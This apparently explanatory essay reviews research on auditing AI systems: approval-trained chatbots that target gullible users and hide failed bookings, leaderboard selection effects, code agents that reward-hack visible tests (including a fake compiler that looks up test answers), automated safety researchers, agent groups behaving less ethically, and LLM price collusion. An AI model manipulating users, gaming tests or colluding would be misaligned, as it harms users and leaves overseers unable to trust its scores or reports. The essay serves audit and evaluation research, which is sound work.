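Williams and colleagues tested whether the chatbot relied on the word "gullible" to identify gameable users by running variants with different clues, in which half the users were gameable. When both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation and made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another variant, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the descriptions of gullibility. An auditor who tested it with obviously vulnerable characters might therefore choose ones that don't trigger the harmful behaviour.

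### Tests that showed nothing wrong

If a chatbot gave harmful advice in every conversation with the susceptible 2% and in no others, an auditor who read 1,000 random conversations would find about 20 bad ones. A standard test could find none, because its questions usually don't describe the person asking.

Williams and colleagues ran two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. Training often had no effect on any of the three scores, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores did not differ from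 the original model's.

Adding a sycophancy test, the obvious remedy for the GPT-4o incident, could miss this behaviour. In these experiments, a chatbot could learn to encourage a gambler without becoming more likely to agree with a wrong quiz answer, even though both are ways of telling people what they want to hear.

Asking the model about its conduct was no more revealing. The researchers asked one trained chatbot whether someone who had never tried methamphetamine should use it, and the chatbot strongly advised against it. When they added two lines describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug. Yet it also said that recommending substance use was never excusable. When they had it write out its reasoning before each answer, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

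Another language model could sometimes detect the chatbot's faults by judging its answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. It caught the blatant faults in the therapy and political settings but often missed subtler ones in the other two. The researchers point out that only someone involved in the training can run this check, because only they have those conversations. An outside auditor would need access to them, or at least a good description of the users and of the information the chatbot had about each one.

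All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of the settings were rather contrived, such as a booking tool that failed every time. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. For targeting, they need to assume only that a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which seems a modest assumption. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human annotators' ratings could lead models to mislead those annotators on factual and coding questions. The experiments provide much less evidence about long relationships with a chatbot. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

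### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

A company can also train a model on the approval of customers, voters or readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper from October 2025, El and Zou expected such training to make models more competitive but less aligned, which here means less truthful and safe. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

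OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience. It took on a character, read two competing texts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model that wrote the texts on the winning ones and discards the rest. Text feedback also trains it to predict what audience members thought of the texts.

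Harm was measured by asking GPT-4o a set of questions, called probes, about each finished text. The table shows how often each probe found a fault before and after training, averaged over three runs, with the relative change in brackets.

| Fault | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
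| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.22% (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% (+12.5%) | 29.9% (+11.9%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Llama | 23.0% | 24.4% (+6.2%) | 25.0% (+8.5%) |
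| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative changes can be misleading. Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation is about three more posts containing it in every hundred, and its rate was still lower than Llama's. Llama's 39.8% increase in unsafe encouragement is about four more posts in every thousand. Some of the smaller changes are no larger than the variation between runs.

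The gains in approval are also easy to misread. They measure how far the trained model's share of choices rose above an even 50%. Each customer had to buy one of the two products, so the "6.3% increase in sales" in the paper's abstract doesn't mean that customers bought more. The abstract pairs this gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's share by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The abstract's election figures combine a gain for Llama with increases in disinformation and populism for Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

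Success and harm don't always go together. Qwen gained at most half a point in sales, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by about half with one training method and two-fifths with the other. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful, but not the claim that a model must become less truthful to succeed in each market.

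### What simulated audiences and graders can show

To check one result with people, El and Zou recruited 40 participants, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed them pairs of product descriptions, one from a model before training and one from the same model afterwards. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the simulated customers' preference rate, and is good evidence that the persuasiveness carried over to real readers. However, the paper's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the p-value of under 0.001 overstates the certainty of the result.

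The check can't show that deception persuaded people. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would probably contain any. Most of the gain probably came from better or livelier writing, which may include vague praise that the probe doesn't flag. El and Zou also didn't test whether training made election speeches or social media posts more persuasive to people.

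The choice of simulated audience also affected the results. The first audience consisted of characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Approval rose about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose by 9.2% on average, entirely because of one large increase for Qwen; it fell for the other three combinations of model and method. El and Zou acknowledge that these two probes are more sensitive to how the audience is described.

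The probes measure something narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation probe checks whether a text introduces numbers that aren't in the source. It would catch a post that raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80, as one of Qwen's or Llama's did, but would miss a false accusation that contained no number. It would also count a true figure from the model's general knowledge as disinformation. The misrepresentation probe has a similar problem. After text feedback, a model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material. The claim was unsupported but may have been true.

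El and Zou compared each probe with human judgement on 20 examples. Most probes agreed well, but the one for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten posts that a person judged unsafe. A sample of 20 is enough to find a badly broken probe but too small to measure error rates of 1% or 2%, which matter here because several of the faults are that rare. If training changed the style of the posts in a way that made GPT-4o more likely to flag them, part of the increase could be an artefact of the grader.

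Real markets also have ways to correct a seller that the simulation lacks. The simulated customer chooses once, never receives the watch case, and can't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou recognise that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. The experiment also didn't include rival companies that kept adapting to each other, so the "race to the bottom" they warn of is a prediction. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log blog post responding to the paper, connects it with economists' work on AI agents that respond to one another and collude over prices.

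When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's service refused the job, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Someone testing only the finished models could not have found this safeguard, because it restricts who may start the loop and for what purpose.

### A missing test or a loop that creates faults

The first of two explanations for the GPT-4o incident is that OpenAI didn't test for a fault it already knew about. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that a 2023 study by Anthropic had found that models of human preference often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. OpenAI had discussed the danger itself, and its users noticed the fault within days, which suggests it wasn't hard to detect. If this explanation is right, OpenAI could keep the training much as it was, provided it added a good test and refused to release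 models that failed it.

The second explanation is that training on approval keeps producing faults, and flattery was the one people noticed. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. If the experts are right, a test for flattery would leave the incentive to win approval in place, and training might next produce a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

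These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer puts a test inside the loop and keeps training. Williams and colleagues did something close to this by having GPT-4o-mini read the simulated conversations and remove the harmful ones before each round of training. In the booking setting, the chatbot no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it let many of these conversations through.

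In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the chatbot remained harmful in the therapy setting, although its scores on the public tests improved.

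That is fairly strong evidence for the second explanation, at least in a simulation where users reliably reward bad behaviour. The first explanation could still be right about GPT-4o, because the April fault was old, blatant and general, and a decent sycophancy test would quite possibly have stopped that release. El and Zou's results can't settle the question, because they used their probes to measure the models but didn't train against the probes. They suggest trying that next, and warn that no set of individual probes will cover every fault.

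An auditor could look for this difference at a real company by keeping some tests out of the optimisation loop. After the developer adds a sycophancy test, the auditor could also measure other ways of winning approval over the following releases, such as hiding errors or encouraging dependence, using conversations the developer has never seen. If these other faults stay rare while sycophancy falls, the problem was probably mostly a missing test. If they become more common, the training is still rewarding approval at the user's expense. The auditor would have to keep replacing the conversations, because once developers know which ones a model fails, they can revise the model until it passes.

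## Models chosen by their test scores

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by building several versions, testing each one and releasing whichever scores highest. OpenAI did something similar when it used A/B tests to help choose the GPT-4o update. Because of this selection, the winner's score will usually overestimate its ability, even if the test is fair and nobody cheats.

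### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 22 points should win about 53% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, then published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The conference version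 adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked its operators why Cohere's model appeared so rarely. The researchers disclose this, and their most useful evidence is an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They submitted the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them.

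### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose that a company submits *n* variants that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$. Voters and questions vary, so each measured score includes a random error with standard error $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest measured score is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%, and the best of the 27 scores about two standard errors too high on average.

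The 95% confidence intervals for Cohere's two identical entries extended about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11. The last column uses that standard error.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 29 |

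An auditor who sees only the released model and its score of 1,222 can't correct for this. The best estimate of the model's true score is 1,222 if the company tested only that variant, but 1,200 if it tested 27 equally good ones. The auditor would need to know how many variants the company tested, and preferably each one's score, because the correction also depends on how much the variants really differ.

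### The operators' reply

LMArena, which ran the site, disputes most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It regards the difference between the two scores for Cohere's model as ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a company that can submit several times and keep the best result benefits from noise.

LMArena's better argument is that the excess in a selected model's score is temporary, because people keep voting after its release and those votes played no part in selecting it. LMArena's analysis puts the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as votes accumulate. If the 50 variants were equally good, 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, so the best of 27 would score about 10 points too high. The excess shrinks more slowly if the site keeps the votes from before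 the release. If it pooled 3,000 of those with 2,000 later votes, three-fifths of the excess would remain.

The two sides also disagree about a simulation. Singh and colleagues report that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper says 100 points from 10 variants. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice produced the result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the measured scores. With a standard error of 11 points, only about a sixth of that gain would be luck, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that really wins more votes. LMArena approves of choosing variants this way because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

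Whether a model chosen by its vote-based score is good depends on what wins votes. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the version that Meta had published. An auditor who used the customised entry's score to judge the published version would have been judging the wrong model. Fresh votes on the customised entry would not have exposed this mistake, since that entry may well have deserved its score.

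Testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also found that training a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, rather than none, raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Still, a company that trains on Arena's questions and votes has made the leaderboard part of its training loop.

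### What the site changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy and said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that future rules would explicitly allow every provider to test multiple variants, which suggests that the published rules had not been clear. Pre-release testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

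Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants each provider could test at once, for example at three, but it did neither. LMArena's policy from that September (LMArena, 2025) allows all providers to test multiple variants, and Arena's later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still does. Arena sends the results to the provider privately, and the provider can withdraw a variant during testing.

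Other changes do help. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began labelling the score of any model tested anonymously "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. (LMArena had first proposed 2,000 votes, and only for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel.) Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a provider that wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. That addresses the Llama 4 problem directly. But no rule requires a provider to say how many variants it tried, so outsiders still can't calculate the correction.

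### A safety test as a release gate

A safety test also selects models if a developer releases only those that pass. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, and 200 of them have a dangerous flaw. (Having 1,000 candidates is unrealistic for big models, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The test flags 180 of the flawed candidates and none of the sound ones.

The developer could discard the 180 failures or patch each one until it passes. Suppose half of the patches remove the flaw and the other half change only the behaviour that the test measures.

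| | Discard failures | Patch failures |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 820 | 1,000 |
| Flawed models the test missed | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed models patched to pass | 0 | 90 |
| Share of released models with the flaw | 2.4% | 11% |
| Pass rate if an auditor repeats the test | 100% | 100% |

Patching is better than releasing every model unpatched, because it reduces the number of flawed models from 200 to 110. But a pass is much weaker evidence when the developer patched the failures than when the developer discarded them. This is true even if the two groups are the same size. If the developer replaced the 180 discarded models with new ones trained in the same way as before, and kept only those that passed, about 2.4% of the group would still be flawed. Patching would match that figure only if about 98% of the patches were real repairs.

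A developer that has spent months on one large model will probably, and reasonably, prefer to patch it rather than discard it. The auditor then needs information that repeating the test can't provide: which models failed earlier, what the developer changed, and whether it used the failed questions to decide what to change.

### Code agents that improve the wrong score

The assumption that half the patches are superficial is only illustrative. Experiments with programming agents give some idea of how often a gain on a visible test fails to carry over. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, counts an optimisation as a reward hack if it improves the score the agent can see but not a hidden score that better reflects real use.

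*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints and extends that paper, which was earlier work by the same team. Its agents used three leading models from late 2025. At each of 100 steps, an agent edited a program, ran the visible test, and chose which version to develop further. In 43 tasks, it tried to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8% of these optimisations, the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. The rate was 46.8% on ten problems such as scheduling and packing, where the agent could see results for only some of the test cases.

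On the kernel tasks, the gap between the success rates on the two scores grew with more optimisation, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Early steps may have produced most of the real improvements, leaving later ones to produce changes that helped only the visible score.

This definition of "reward hacking" includes failures that involve no cheating. For example, a kernel might really run twice as fast, yet make no measurable difference to a training run that spends very little time on it. The figures are therefore good evidence about how far to trust the visible score, but weaker evidence about how often agents try to deceive anyone.

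One case in SpecBench did involve an outright fake. An agent had to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a computer. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a program that merely recognised the visible test programs and looked up their correct outputs in a table. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

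Zhao and colleagues also had agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking. On the kernel tasks, reviews after a random 15% of steps reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't reduce it. This uneven pattern may be partly chance. On the other problems, reward hacking was more common with a review after every improvement (64.8%) than without reviews (44.1%).

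Selection by score doesn't always have this effect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents chosen by a grade that did not measure reward hacking, and tested them on 38 combinations of kernel and training setting. Later agents hacked less than earlier ones, although the experiment couldn't show which changes were responsible. An auditor who finds a selection loop has reason to test further, but can't assume the tests will find a fault.

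### Automated alignment researchers

A developer can also run this kind of loop on safety scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

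The score combined three to five public benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be 0, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. This precaution seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against just one benchmark did not generalise.

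The agents never saw the test questions. Another model read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, and the operating system blocked their access to one extra benchmark for each fault. On these held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. But Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so the scores were no longer an independent check on the chosen methods. For that they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and grades its behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

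This is fairly strong evidence that the agents reduced the faults themselves as well as the scores. The size of the gains is less certain because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the best of roughly 150 methods will have a score that is too high, for the same reason as the best of 27 Arena variants. Some agents noticed this too. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called rerunning "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was the only kind of cheating that got a method into the top three.

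The study also had a gate meant to reject methods that made a model less capable. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a short summary of the study, says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The full study is more cautious. The gate used only 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, so it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed the gate, but some probably made the model worse at following instructions.

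In a later experiment, a small trial of using AI to build its successors, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It selected the best candidate by Petri score, after rejecting those that became more aware of being tested or refused too many harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best candidate scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The improvement may be real, but Petri was an independent check in the first experiment only because nobody used it to select methods, and here the agent was optimising for its score. An auditor would want a different test before treating 65% as a measure of safety.

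### How far fresh tests help

If selection makes tests less reliable, an auditor could keep writing new ones. This works well when luck has inflated the scores. If the best of 27 equal Arena variants were scored again from new votes alone, its score would average 1,200, however high the winning score was.

New tests can also distinguish the two groups of models in the release-gate example. Suppose a second test finds 90% of flawed models, independently of what the first test found. It would flag 18 of the 820 models in the group with discarded failures, and 99 of the 1,000 in the patched group. If the developer patched those 99 and half of the patches were again superficial, about 60 flawed models would remain. Testing and patching the same way with a third test would reduce that to 33, and with a fourth to 18, which is under 2% of the group. Repeating the first test instead would leave all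 110 flawed models in the patched group.

The calculation depends on the new tests being different in kind from the old ones. SpecBench tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the more than 900 programs in a standard suite its developers used. On SpecBench's hidden tests it scored 83.3%, mostly because it failed to reject invalid programs. The standard suite checked only valid programs, and the compiler passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined valid code in new ways. An auditor could have written hundreds more valid programs without finding the fault. Fresh Arena votes have the same limitation, because they still measure what voters like.

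Giving the developer better tests does not fully solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

As with sycophancy tests, a developer can also revise a model until it passes. If the test can stop a release, the developer has to learn at least whether the model passed. Keeping the questions secret slows the developer down, and a bare pass or fail reveals less than a list of failures, but after enough attempts a model can pass by luck or through a superficial patch. An auditor can avoid this by never telling the developer the result, but then the test can't stop the release of a bad model. It is more practical to limit the number of attempts, record every one, and keep a separate test that plays no part in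 the release decision.

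## Groups of agents tested one at a time

A test that plays no part in the release decision can measure one model accurately and still poorly predict what many copies of it will do together. Companies increasingly run AI models as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents work in groups that divide up a job, and others deal with other companies' agents. Even if an auditor correctly finds that each agent behaves well, it can be wrong to infer that the group will too. That inference failed badly in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing separately made contact with one another and attacked another company.

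### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Composition means joining components into a larger system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, asked whether fairness survives it. Their main standard is individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. If $\mathcal{D}(u,v)$ measures how much two people differ for a given task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_u$ and $p_v$ are their chances of a positive outcome, a fair system satisfies

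$$|p_u-p_v|\le \mathcal{D}(u,v)$$

The running example is a web page with room for one advert and two advertisers competing for it, one for jobs and one for household goods. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the distance between them for that task is 0, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ann is more likely than Ben to buy household goods, and the distance between them for that task is 0.5. The household advertiser bids for Ann with probability 0.7 and for Ben with 0.2. Both advertisers meet the standard.

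The household advertiser pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Ann therefore sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64. The gap should be 0 but is 0.4, and an auditor who tested either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, whatever the rule for choosing between the bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result, provided that each task distinguishes between people at all.

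The platform can avoid the problem by picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids. Ann and Ben then each see the job advert with probability 0.4. Neither advertiser has to change its bidding, but they lose some business, since Ann's chance of seeing any advert falls from 94% to 75% and Ben's from 84% to 50%. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components which look unfair can form a fair system, so a failed component test doesn't prove that the system is unfair. Decisions made in sequence, such as the stages of hiring, raise similar problems.

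Correcting the overall balance between men and women can hide the exclusion of a smaller group. In another of their examples, the household advertiser bids mainly for new mothers, and the job advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women. It raises its bids for all women and wins more who aren't mothers, until its figures for men and women match, but mothers still don't see the advert. The job advertiser may have no way to notice this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

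### Twenty steps that each work 98% of the time

Suppose a group of agents completes a job in 20 steps, and each step obeys some constraint, such as keeping customers' data private, 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all 20 obey it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The group would break the constraint in about a third of its jobs, but an auditor testing one step at a time would see a failure rate of only 2%.

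Real steps are rarely independent, and one agent may correct another.

| Relation between the steps | Chance that the whole job obeys the constraint |
|---|---|
| Failures never occur in the same job | 60% |
| Independent failures | 67% |
| Independent, and a reviewer repairs half of the failures | 82% |
| Independent, and a reviewer repairs 90% of the failures | 96% |
| All steps fail together or not at all | 98% |

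Copies of one model may well tend to fail on the same jobs, which would move the success rate for the whole job towards 98%. But copies are also worse at reviewing each other's work, because one is likely to miss what another missed. A reviewer would have to fix about 95% of failures for the whole job to be as reliable as a single step.

The table also assumes that the 98% compliance rate for each step stays the same inside the group. If an agent that sees only a fragment of the job obeys the constraint 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 independent steps comply drops to 36%. An auditor who tested the same agent on the whole job would not measure the 95% rate.

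### A consultancy and a software team made of agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with groups built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They define an "AI Organization" as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate, and share a goal.

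Ten of their 12 tasks went to a consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communications director wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled each request on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised. For example, a regional bank wanted to expand and raise its profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued by discriminating against some borrowers. The single agent received the same request, a list of the roles, and instructions to simulate the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

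The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a manager divided the work among programmers who approved each other's code. One was to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

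Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consultancy, an AI grader scored business performance with a rubric from consulting competitions and ethics with one adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so "ethics" means keeping to the developer's own rules. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted views and false articles, or costs and missed sepsis cases.

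The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, groups achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically on all three kinds of task. About a fifth of the ethics gap on consultancy tasks arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Removing refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale.

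Shen and colleagues also had 74 proposals rated by crowdworkers who did not know which kind of system had written each one. The crowdworkers gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38, while the AI grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is smaller in the human ratings but still large. Because the crowdworkers were not specialists in ethics and their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

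### How the groups lost the constraint

The transcripts suggest that dividing the task was part of the cause. Agents with a broad role in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches mostly just did that work. Single agents worked on the whole problem and always discussed its ethics. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but groups almost always relied on a language model alone.

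The groups also failed to correct themselves. When an agent in the consultancy objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal drew on the agents that had cooperated. This is a kind of unintended selection. In one run of the news task, a programmer wrote a fairly balanced ranking method and then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, so in terms of the 20-step example, they repaired few failures.

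The evidence for this account comes mostly from reading transcripts, so it is weaker than the scores. Shen and colleagues do report that simple forms of added review failed to close the gap. They also found that varying the consultancy's size, structure and connections across 90 sampled groups made little difference.

The choice of model made far more difference. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. It remained in the news task, where ethics scores rose by about 0.21 for both single agents and groups. A group of Opus 4.5 agents therefore scored higher on ethics in the news task than a single Opus 4.1 agent, which matters to an auditor who cares about the level of harm rather than the gap. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and groups of GPT-5-mini agents often failed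 to send or format their emails correctly.

The researchers chose tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, so the results don't show how often groups misbehave in ordinary work. They claim only that good behaviour in a single agent sometimes doesn't carry over to a group. The Opus 4.5 results support this well because the same upgrade closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third, which an auditor could not have predicted from tests of the single agent.

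### Pricing agents with different owners

An auditor of a consultancy or software team can ask one company for access to all its agents, but in a market, competing companies own the agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two firms that each left pricing to a language model. In each of 300 periods, each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The two agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told either that its rival was a computer.

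Each item costs 1 to make. Under the paper's demand formula, both firms charge about 1.47 if each sets its most profitable price given the other's. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93.

| Prices | First firm's profit per period | Second firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

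A firm that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 gains 7 while its rival's price stays the same. If the rival responds and both end up at 1.47, the first firm loses 12 every period. Two firms that expect a price cut to start a price war may therefore keep prices high without any agreement.

The researchers used GPT-4 because it had done best in a preliminary test of setting prices as a monopolist. A company could reasonably run the same test on a single pricing agent before buying it. When GPT-4 competed against a copy of itself, it settled on prices above the competitive level. All the agents had instructions to put long-run profit first. One version of the instructions repeated that aim, and the other encouraged bolder experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices than the second, sometimes even above the monopoly level,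 and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

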